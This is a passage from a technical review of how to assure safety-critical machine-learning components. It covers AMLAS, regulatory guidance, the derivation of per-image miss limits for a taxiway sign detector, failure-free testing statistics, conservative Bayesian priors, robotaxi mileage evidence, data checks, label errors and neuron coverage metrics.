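The proposal is mainly useful as a checklist, particularly for data, which the older military tasks hardly cover. It is weak evidence of how much confidence the activities add, because it comes from an invented programme and does not compare real components developed at different levels. The papers also state that they represent their authors' views, not Navy policy.

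### AMLAS and the missing levels

AMLAS starts from the claims that a safety case has to support. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. In each stage, developers produce evidence and fill in a template for the corresponding part of the safety argument.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. They suggest using a careful human driver as the benchmark for how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable. That figure and the number of stop signs along those miles give an acceptable miss rate per sign, which is then converted to a rate per frame using the camera's frame rate and the car's decision rule. In their example, the detector must find a sign within 80 metres in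 95% of frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres.

For training, the developers translate these requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score combines missed objects, false alarms and location errors. The model must also reach this score in rain, fog and glare, and when the sign is damaged or partly hidden. Combining three safety requirements into one score is risky because a detector could offset more missed signs by locating the others better. Paterson and colleagues therefore want developers to show that a model with the required score also meets the three original requirements. They list the choice of precise metrics among the open questions.

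AMLAS does not grade its activities, and all eighteen in the 2025 version apply to every component. Rigour can still vary. Hawkins and colleagues say that independence should be proportionate to how critical the model is, so a critical model might need checkers from another organisation as well as separate data. A backup that doesn't use machine learning can also justify less demanding requirements for the learned component. Developers must carry out at least one verification activity for each safety requirement and argue that what they did was sufficient.

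Two teams could therefore both follow AMLAS with very different amounts of evidence, and reviewers would have to notice the difference in the safety cases. AMLAS avoids the false precision of a level, but it gives developers no advance indication of how much work will be enough. Teams have applied it to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts, which suggests that it is practical to use. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it produces clear safety cases, and they don't estimate how much confidence any activity adds.

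In *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (2024), Lange, Coronado and colleagues, including Nagy, proposed combining AMLAS with the Navy tasks to help a commander decide whether to use a learned model in a particular operation. The commander would learn from the AMLAS argument which environments the model suits and whether more data could justify using it elsewhere. The level of rigour would indicate whether the model's developers had worked carefully enough for the mission.

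Lange and colleagues ask whether weak rigour undermines any of the AMLAS argument, but don't answer. The answer probably depends on which task the developers skipped. If they didn't set test data aside (Task 8), the model may have trained on the test images, so a good test score means little. Failing to justify the choice of AI over conventional code (Task 2) doesn't make the test score any less informative. A single level of rigour can't express this difference. It would be more useful to link each task to the claims that depend on it, so that a reviewer could see which claims lose support when a task is skipped.

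### Guidance from regulators and standards bodies

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its AI concept paper in March 2024. The paper distinguishes Level 1 applications, which assist a person, from Level 2 applications, in which a person and an AI system work as a team. These levels describe how people and machines share the work and are not levels of rigour. The objectives a developer must meet, and the need for independence, depend on the application's level and on how serious a failure would be.

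*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) notes that EASA's paper proposes linking failure targets to the performance of learned components but doesn't explain how to derive one from the other. In November 2025 EASA followed the paper with a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

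Aircraft makers and their suppliers have been preparing a more detailed standard, with the planned designation ARP6983/ED-324, through two committees, SAE G-34 in the United States and EUROCAE WG-114 in Europe. Pai, whose work has informed the committees, wrote in 2025 that the text was still in progress and unpublished, which ruled out comparing it with other methods.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which remains the source of the ASIL levels, and has developers justify their evidence in a structured assurance argument. AMLAS was one of its influences.

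ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, covers functional safety more generally. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II technology doesn't fully fit those standards, but engineers can find other methods to fill the gaps. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. The report also classifies uses, from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI that can't affect one. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have been developing a specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

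EASA's concept paper, ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 help developers decide which work to do, but none gives a probability or a likelihood ratio for the result of a task. An assessor can tell from a component's Class II classification that extra methods are necessary, but not how convincing those methods are. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still see gaps to close before autonomous AI systems reach a level of integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems.

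### From a failure target to a limit for each image

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, expects aviation authorities to require both a level of rigour and a failure target for learned components. The level would address development mistakes, as it does for conventional software, and the target would address the errors that even a carefully trained network makes.

A trained network that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are not random in the way that a worn valve's failures are. Pai's justification for a failure probability is that the images themselves arrive with certain frequencies:

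failure probability = sum of P(x) over every input x that gets a wrong answer

P(x) is the probability of meeting input x in use. The formula also applies to a conventional program with a fault, but engineers would try to remove that fault instead of accepting a failure rate.

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A network processes images from a forward-facing camera, and a simple rule determines whether a sign is present from the number of detections. The pilot is still the main protection, so a missing or false warning is a minor failure condition, with a target probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

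In an earlier safety assessment, Dmitriev and colleagues divided this target among the system's parts and allowed 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. Because an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000. Pai states the halved figure per flight but applies it to a single sign in the calculation.

The system has little time to find the sign. At 30 knots, an aircraft travels about 46 metres during the 3 seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and another 20 metres while braking. If the network can detect a sign from 85 metres away, about 19 metres remain, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. The window of 12 images therefore corresponds to about 10 images per second.

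The counting rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The system fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. Suppose the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of exactly k misses is then C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k images it misses. Adding the cases from 7 to 12 gives

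P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), for k = 7 to 12

The first term is usually the largest. With p = 0.1, it is 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5, or about 0.47 in 10,000, and the other five terms bring the total to 0.50 in 10,000.

| Miss rate per image | Missed signs per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 0.124 | 2.0 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 |
| 0.20 | 39 |

A miss rate of about 0.124 just meets the target. Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin, so a network that misses the sign in a tenth of its images would be acceptable.

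The limit depends heavily on the counting rule. The network could miss about 17% of images if the rule required 5 detections, but only about 8% if it required 7. The earlier assessment chose 5 detections and a miss rate of up to 19%, for which Pai's formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the target. A more lenient rule would also make false alarms more likely. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the present requirements too optimistic.

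This derivation turns a safety target into a training goal, which AMLAS and the Navy tasks leave developers to work out themselves. It doesn't provide confidence that a particular network meets the target, and Pai doesn't estimate how much the accompanying level of rigour would add to that confidence.

### When misses come together

The calculation assumes that missing the sign in one image does not make missing it in the next more likely. Pai acknowledges that this is false. Images a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so if glare hides the sign in one, it probably hides it in the next.

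The table shows how much this matters in a simple model where the network's miss rate varies from sign to sign, because of weather, light or dirt, but averages 10%. The miss rate follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for an uncertain probability. A correlation of 0 means that misses are independent, and 1 means that the network misses either all 12 images of a sign or none.

| Correlation between images of the same sign | Missed signs per 10,000 |
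|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 81 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 uses up nearly all of Pai's margin. At 0.1, which is still weak for images so close together, the system misses about 40 times as many signs as the target allows. Yet in every row, the network meets the limit of one missed image in ten.

Assuming independence also gives implausibly good results. By Pai's formula, a network that missed 2% of images would overlook fewer than 1 sign in a billion, a figure aviation normally associates with catastrophic failure conditions. Snow on a few signs would make this false. If 2 signs in 10,000 were so obscured that the network missed them in nearly every image, they would use up the whole target of 2 missed signs in 10,000, but they would raise the average miss rate per image by only about 0.02 percentage points, which developers would hardly notice in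 a test score.

Pai defends the independence assumption by arguing that it is used only to set the requirements. Developers would have to check the finished component on realistic sequences of images, against both the overall target and the limit for single images. Pai also argues that the derived requirements are a tolerable worst case, because random misses lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure.

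The defence works for the overall target, because a count of missed signs in realistic sequences doesn't rely on independence, but it fails for the limit on single images. As the table shows, a network can satisfy that limit and still do far worse than the random model. A network can also exceed the limit and still be safe in this respect. If it always missed the six most distant images of a sign and always detected the six nearest, it would miss half of all images but confirm every sign.

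The limit is thus a useful guide for training, but the safety claim is about signs, so the evidence for it has to be based on signs rather than individual images. This affects how much test data developers need. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images would be enough to estimate the miss rate per image to within 0.012, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. If developers collected these images in sequences of 12, they would have only about 2,200 approaches to a sign. A detector that missed exactly 2 signs in 10,000 would have a 64% chance of confirming the sign in every approach, and a detector twice as bad would still have a 41% chance.

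## How much confidence testing and operating experience can give

Developers can test the claim that a sign detector misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 flights by running it on many flights and counting the misses. The result is easiest to interpret when there are no misses. A short formula then gives the number of flights they need, provided every flight has the same chance of a miss and one flight's result doesn't affect the next.

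### The number of failure-free trials

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial. It survives one trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The developers choose a confidence level c and want a component at the limit of what they would accept to survive with probability of only 1 − c. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − c and taking logarithms gives

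n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

With c = 0.95 and p = 0.0002, n is about 15,000 flights. At this confidence level n is roughly 3/p, so a target ten times stricter needs ten times as many trials.

| Failure target | Failure-free trials at 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 2 in 10,000 flights | 15,000 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

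Three billion hours is about 340,000 years.

Good components often fail such a test. A detector that misses 1 sign in 10,000 flights is twice as good as the target requires, but has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 flights without a miss. To pass nine times out of ten, it would have to miss fewer than about 1 sign in 140,000 flights. Developers can instead plan a test that allows one miss, which needs about 23,700 flights for the same confidence level. The detector that misses 1 sign in 10,000 flights would have a 31% chance of passing that test.

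Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means that a system worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures. This limits how many bad detectors pass. The confidence level is not the probability that the claim is true, because the share of passing detectors that are bad also depends on how many were bad before the test.

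Suppose a detector misses signs at one of two rates: 1 in 10,000 flights, which meets the target, or 3 in 10,000, which doesn't. It would pass the 15,000-flight test 22% of the time at the lower rate and 1.1% of the time at the higher rate, a likelihood ratio of about 20. An assessor who was 50% confident beforehand that the detector met the target should be 95% confident after a pass. One who started at 10% should rise to 69%, and one who started at 1% should rise to only 17%. The test's statistical confidence level is 95% in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the assessor's prior confidence.

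### Why testing alone can't support very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure of a system that fails once in a billion 10-hour missions. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average, and ten thousand copies running side by side would still take 114 years. Running tests faster than real time has limited benefit, because a flight control system handles 10 or more inputs a second and testers also have to determine whether each output was right.

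Developers usually fix the faults they find, so the failure rate should fall as testing goes on. Reliability growth models extrapolate this trend. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to appear.

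Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early. The rest take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

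How much redundancy improves reliability depends on whether the redundant parts fail independently. Separate teams could write three versions of a program, which then vote on each output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the system runs once a second, it fails about once in 10^8 hours when the versions fail independently, but its failure probability could be as high as 1 in 100 per hour when they do not. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Experiments can detect dependence this strong, but Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can rule out the much rarer joint failures that would matter in an aircraft.

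Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what someone with no useful prior belief could conclude from failure-free operation:

probability of surviving t more hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t), after t₀ hours without failure

After 1,000 hours of testing without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 hours is 50%, and the chance of surviving a billion is about one in a million. An assessor who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing must essentially have believed that figure before testing began.

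Given these results, testing can still be useful for moderate reliability targets. Fifteen thousand flights may be expensive, but developers can replay recorded flights, and a shutdown system with a target of 1 in 1,000 needs only a few thousand demands. Standards do not always make clear which targets are too high to demonstrate by testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for SIL 4 but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

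### Adding a cautious prior belief

Reviews, simulations and analyses may already have given assessors some confidence in a component, and Bayes' rule can combine this with test results. But the rule needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor only has to state a belief that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below this figure". Many full priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed an early version for experts who can state only part of a full prior.

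Zhao and colleagues give a formula for confidence in a claim. Let the assessor have confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, an engineering goal stricter than the claimed bound p. After n trials without failure:

confidence in the claim ≥ θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The worst prior puts all of the doubt, 1 − θ, just above p. A component with a failure probability just above p makes the claim false, but it is more likely to pass the tests than a component with any higher failure probability.

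For the sign detector, p is 2 in 10,000. Suppose earlier work has made the developers 90% confident that it misses at most 2 in 100,000. Their odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test has to provide a likelihood ratio of 19/9, or about 2.1. This takes 4,150 failure-free flights. If they had started with 50% confidence, they would need 16,400 failure-free flights, and with 10%, 28,600.

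Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to automated cars. US drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the trial-number formula, showing with 95% confidence that automated cars match that rate takes 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

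The 69 million miles raise confidence from 90% to 95%, so most of the confidence has to exist before road testing begins. Zhao and colleagues suggest this earlier confidence could come from a simple, conventionally verified safety system that stops the car when the learned parts fail. A belief that the cars are merely as safe as people does not count, because the method requires ε to be lower than p. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than ε.

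A single failure can greatly increase the mileage needed. With the same 90% prior belief, supporting a claim of fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles would take about 190 million miles without a death, but 3.9 billion miles with one. The second figure is so large because, under the worst prior for that case, a safe car would kill someone only once in 10^15 miles, the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues allow. At that rate, a death would be extremely unlikely, so it is strong evidence that the car is not safe. An assessor who could justify a higher minimum rate would need fewer miles.

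Priors that look neutral can be too favourable. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered software that must handle its next 46 demands correctly with about 99% probability. A uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely, requires 4,602 failure-free demands. When they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure probability and assumed the worst case within each range, the requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries. The full uniform prior required only about a tenth as much testing because it included details that no evidence supported.

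### A chance of zero failures

The prior belief can also be that the software is perfect in Rushby's sense, with no dangerous faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from a probability P that this is true. If the software does have faults, let it fail with probability q per demand. After n demands without failure, the probability of surviving the next m is at least the lowest value, over all q, of

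[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

If q were close to 1, the tests would have exposed the faults. If it were close to 0, the faults would hardly matter. The worst value lies between these, and for large n the result depends only on P and on the ratio of m to n:

| Prior chance of no faults, P | m is a tenth of n | m equals n | m is ten times n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 48% | 16% |
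| 0.5 | 97% | 83% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 97% | 93% |

If assessors give a safety system an even chance of being free of faults, and a fleet of cars then uses it for a year without a failure, the assessors can be at least 83% confident that a fleet of the same size will get through another year without a failure.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses this reasoning to explain how aircraft software can enter service. If assessors are 95% confident that the software has no faults, n failure-free hours support a prediction for the next 10n hours. Testing for 10,000 hours could therefore support a prediction for the 100,000 hours that a small fleet flies in its first year, and that year's experience would then support predictions for a larger fleet. The safety researcher Philip Koopman criticises this "bootstrapping" process when it relies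 only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it needs justified prior confidence, and that early passengers bear more risk than later ones.

This kind of prior belief suits simple software. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, limits its method to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect". Some error is normal in a perception network, so P for "this network never misses a sign" should be zero. With P = 0 the formula guarantees nothing, however many tests the network passes. One failure in operation also removes the guarantee for a program that began with a high P, unless the assessor has a justified belief about how often the program would fail if it were imperfect.

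Assessors of a learned component can instead use the formula of Zhao and colleagues, which allows a small failure rate, but they still need evidence for θ. A developer's track record provides little. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for someone with no prior opinion, and by that formula ten successes in ten similar projects give a probability of only 11/12 (92%) that the next will succeed. Even this assumes that the projects are alike and that the earlier products really met their targets. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can understand a learned component well enough to be strongly confident in it, and prefer to surround it with simpler, conventional safeguards. But a safeguard that has to recognise pedestrians probably needs a learned component too.

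### Dependent trials, reused data and changed models

Flights on the same day at the same airport share weather, light and signs. If every group of ten flights had identical conditions and the same outcome, 15,000 flights would provide only 1,500 independent trials. Confidence that the miss rate is below 2 in 10,000 would drop from 95% to 26%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied an assessor who has some doubt about independence. At first, conservative confidence was close to the figure that assumes independence. As successes accumulated, the figure assuming independence approached certainty, while conservative confidence grew more slowly, peaked and then fell towards zero. It fell because a system slightly worse than the target, but whose successes come in very long runs, may produce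 an unbroken record more easily than a better system whose trials are independent. A long enough record therefore begins to count as evidence for the worse system. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they note that further testing can therefore be futile when other evidence is weak. Developers can avoid this by finding out how strongly results depend on one another, for example by comparing misses within and between days.

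The trial-number formula also assumes that developers fix the component and the length of the test before seeing any results. Suppose they train ten detectors that each miss exactly 2 signs in 10,000 flights, and test each on its own set of 15,000 flights. Each detector has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 40%. If the developers report only that one, its 95% confidence level is misleading. Reusing a single set of test flights is worse, which is why, under AMLAS, the team that trains the model does not see the final test data.

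After fixing a failure, it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count, which developers are also tempted to do. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright that shows this. In the example with 46 future demands and a uniform prior, one failure raises the total number of demands required from 4,602 to 9,229. If the software failed on the 100th demand and the developer restarted the count, testing would stop after about 4,700. With the conservative priors, one failure raises the total required to between 52,000 and 63,000.

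A bad fix can make software worse, so assuming that a fix changed nothing is not always cautious enough. Retraining is a particular concern because it may alter a network's responses to images unrelated to the failure. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence carries over from one version of a car to the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more testing. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million further miles, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessors had a strong prior belief about the old version and have a weaker one about the new. Moving the same car to another city raises the same problem.

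### Estimating failures from the operational profile

A test also has to contain the conditions of real use in the right proportions. The probabilities of different inputs in use make up the operational profile. The following invented figures for a sign detector show how much depends on it:

| Conditions | Misses | Share of flights at airport A | Share at airport B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 88% |
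| Rain | 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 9% |
| Fog | 1 in 100 | 1% | 3% |
| All flights | | 1.2 misses in 10,000 | 3.2 misses in 10,000 |

The same detector meets the target of 2 in 10,000 at one airport but not at the other. If developers tested it on 15,000 flights without fog, it would have a 76% chance of passing, although under the formula a detector that fails the target should have only a 5% chance. Deliberately choosing difficult cases overstates the failure rate instead, so testers must reweight the results before using them to estimate failures in service.

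Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply this weighting to much smaller regions. They divide a classifier's possible inputs into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate from operating data how likely an input is to fall in each cell, and sample points within the cell to find the share that the classifier gets wrong. This share measures local robustness, meaning how well the classifier's answer holds up under small changes to an input. Then

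failure probability = sum over all cells of (probability of the cell × share of wrong answers in it)

This resembles Pai's sum for the sign detector, but uses cells instead of single inputs. Ordinary operational testing checks individual inputs without considering those nearby. Many robustness tests only check whether any image near a given one produces a wrong answer, even if that error would almost never occur in use. Dong and colleagues instead estimate the share of nearby inputs that the system gets wrong and weight it by how often those inputs arise.

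The method was tested on synthetic and benchmark data, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. A comparison showed that its estimate measures something different from an average of worst-case robustness scores. A network can look fragile by the worst-case score because of images that hardly ever occur. The experiments show that developers can calculate the estimate for a real robot, but confirming it would take a separate count of failures in use.

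For images, there are so many cells that developers can examine only a sample. Splitting each pixel's brightness into just two ranges gives 2^784 cells, or about 10^236, for a 28 by 28 pixel image. The estimated profile is also least reliable where operating data are sparse, so fog that never appeared in the records will get almost no weight. Wrong labels add another error because the method needs the correct answer for each cell.

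*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a method that divides the conditions more coarsely. It sorts a component's results into situations such as "rain, high wind, night" and keeps a separate estimate for each. If the system can't determine whether it was raining, the method splits the observation between the situations in proportion to their probability. For success-or-failure results, the usual measure of uncertainty is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of observations. A detector with 10,000 observations overall but only 18 in snow would have an uncertainty of 0.0002 in a pooled estimate and 0.1 for snow.

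Herd and colleagues tested the method on an object detector trained on road images. The method revealed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden. It still assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each situation, and engineers have to choose the situations. Defining the situations more narrowly makes that assumption more plausible but leaves fewer observations of each one.

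### What fleet mileage can establish

Automated cars now provide more operating experience than road tests ever did. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues reported that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reported 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). It also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

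The injury figures imply about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Random variation in a count of 185 is roughly 15% either way, far too little to explain the difference. The 1,026 is more uncertain because it depends on how well the human benchmark matches the roads and times of day that Waymo's cars drove, and on how completely people report their crashes. Loupia also advises caution about the results because of the method.

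A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's rates, based on about 50 million miles, as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction may not hold in every city, and the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. Even so, an outside study and the company's own figures both show a large reduction, which is strong evidence that these cars have crashed less often than human drivers in the places where they operate.

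Mileage gives weaker evidence about deaths because they are so rare. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have about 3 fatal events in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had driven that distance without a fatal event, the confidence level for matching human drivers would be just under 95%. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, so it may be the wrong benchmark for city taxis. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may expect automated cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than people. Showing at the 95% level that the death rate is a hundred times lower would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, about a hundred times Waymo's total.

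Waymo's total of 271 million miles combines years of driving in several cities. Companies update their software as they go, so only part of that record may count towards the current version.

Developers also learn little about a single learned component from a crash record. A camera network might often miss pedestrians, but the car would still brake if its lidar detected them. The fleet's crash record would look good until engineers removed the lidar or used the network in a cheaper car without one. To assess the network, developers can log its output on every drive and compare it with what the other sensors detected. This comparison finds far more failures per mile than a crash record does, but it can't find pedestrians whom all the sensors missed.

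## What data checks, coverage scores, robustness tests and proofs add

Counting missed signs on realistic flights measures how often a detector fails. Other assurance activities examine the detector's training images, the workings of its network, or its outputs on slightly altered images. Their results can raise confidence in a failure rate only when combined with a further assumption, which often has little evidence to support it.

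### Data checks

In a data check, engineers compare the training and test sets with a description of the conditions in which the component will work, and list any gaps, overlaps and wrong labels. If they find none, they can claim that the data cover the described conditions and that test scores fairly measure the network. To conclude anything about failures in use, they must also assume that the description is complete and that good data produced a good network.

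*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses road signs to show how these assumptions can fail. A car designed for Europe might meet a Chinese sign, which is outside its intended conditions, or a rare European sign that appeared in too few training images. Or the network might be unable to recognise a sign despite having enough images of it, because its training settings were chosen for the best overall score. An audit can reveal that there are too few images of a rare sign, but not that the network failed to learn from adequate images.

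A network can be much less accurate when the data it meets in use differs from its training data. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for a network trained on German road signs. The network correctly classified 96.45% of German test images, but only 88.17% of Belgian and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though the comparison left out sign types that the German data lacked. Its error rate on Chinese signs was about five times its rate on German ones.

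Collecting more data at random fills gaps slowly. If a condition occurs in 1 image in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of missing it. Developers therefore have to look for rare conditions deliberately, though Hodge and colleagues note that some are too dangerous or expensive to record. Conditions can also change after the audit, for instance if fog is thicker than expected or a loose camera mounting starts to vibrate.

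Data checks also establish whether the test data are separate from the training data, as AMLAS requires. Separation is easy to get wrong with video because consecutive frames of the same sign are nearly identical. If developers divide the frames at random, the test set will contain near-copies of training frames.

Suppose a sign detector misses 12% of new images, more than the 10% that Pai's derivation allows. Suppose also that a fifth of the test images have near-copies in the training set, and the detector gets all of those right. Its measured miss rate is then 0.8 × 12% = 9.6%, so it passes. Splitting the training and test data by flight or by airport would prevent this. The split makes a bad detector more likely to fail, so a pass is more convincing, even though the detector itself is no better.

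Wrong labels distort test scores too. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for them. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where workers reviewed only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average across the datasets, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong.

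| Test set | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound recordings | 1.35% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |
| Average of all ten sets | | At least 3.3% |

Workers agreed on a single better label for 1,428 of the 2,916 wrong labels in ImageNet. For the rest, they thought both suggested labels were right, thought neither was, or could not agree, so these cases had no simple correction.

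The label errors did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. However, larger models tended to reproduce the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, which raised their measured scores but made their answers worse. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if mislabelled examples became 6% more prevalent in ImageNet, the smaller ResNet-18 would outperform ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A developer who relied on the original labels could choose the worse model.

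Label errors also limit how low a failure rate a test can show. Even MNIST has 15 wrong labels in 10,000, so a perfect classifier would appear to make 15 mistakes. The sign detector's target is lower, at 2 misses in 10,000, so developers would have to examine every apparent failure by hand, which is feasible when there are few. But this review only covers cases where the network and the label disagree, so it can't reveal signs that both missed. The algorithm Northcutt and colleagues used to flag labels has the same weakness, which is one reason their error rates are minimum figures.

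### Coverage scores

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced an alternative to code coverage that looks at a network's neurons, the small units that each compute a number from the outputs of earlier units:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test / all neurons

Suppose a network has four neurons. One test image pushes neurons 1 and 2 above the threshold, and another does the same for neurons 2 and 3. Together they activate three of the four neurons, so coverage is 75%. Testers can calculate this score from the network and the test inputs, without the correct answers. A high score supports the claim that the tests have exercised most of the network. It matters for safety only if tests that activate more neurons also expose more faults.

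In the *DeepXplore* experiments, the 10,000 MNIST test images together activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of three networks. A test set for malware detectors reached 100%. Once tests have activated every neuron, further tests can't raise the coverage score, even if they reveal new kinds of failure. For example, a neuron that is active for a clear road sign may also be active for a faded one that the network gets wrong.

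Later measures record more detail. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. Neural coverage, or NLC, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, has no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. For a layer with m neurons,

NLC of the layer = (1 / m²) × Σ |covariance of neurons i and j|, over all pairs i and j

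The covariance of two neurons is large if their outputs rise and fall together, and a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores.

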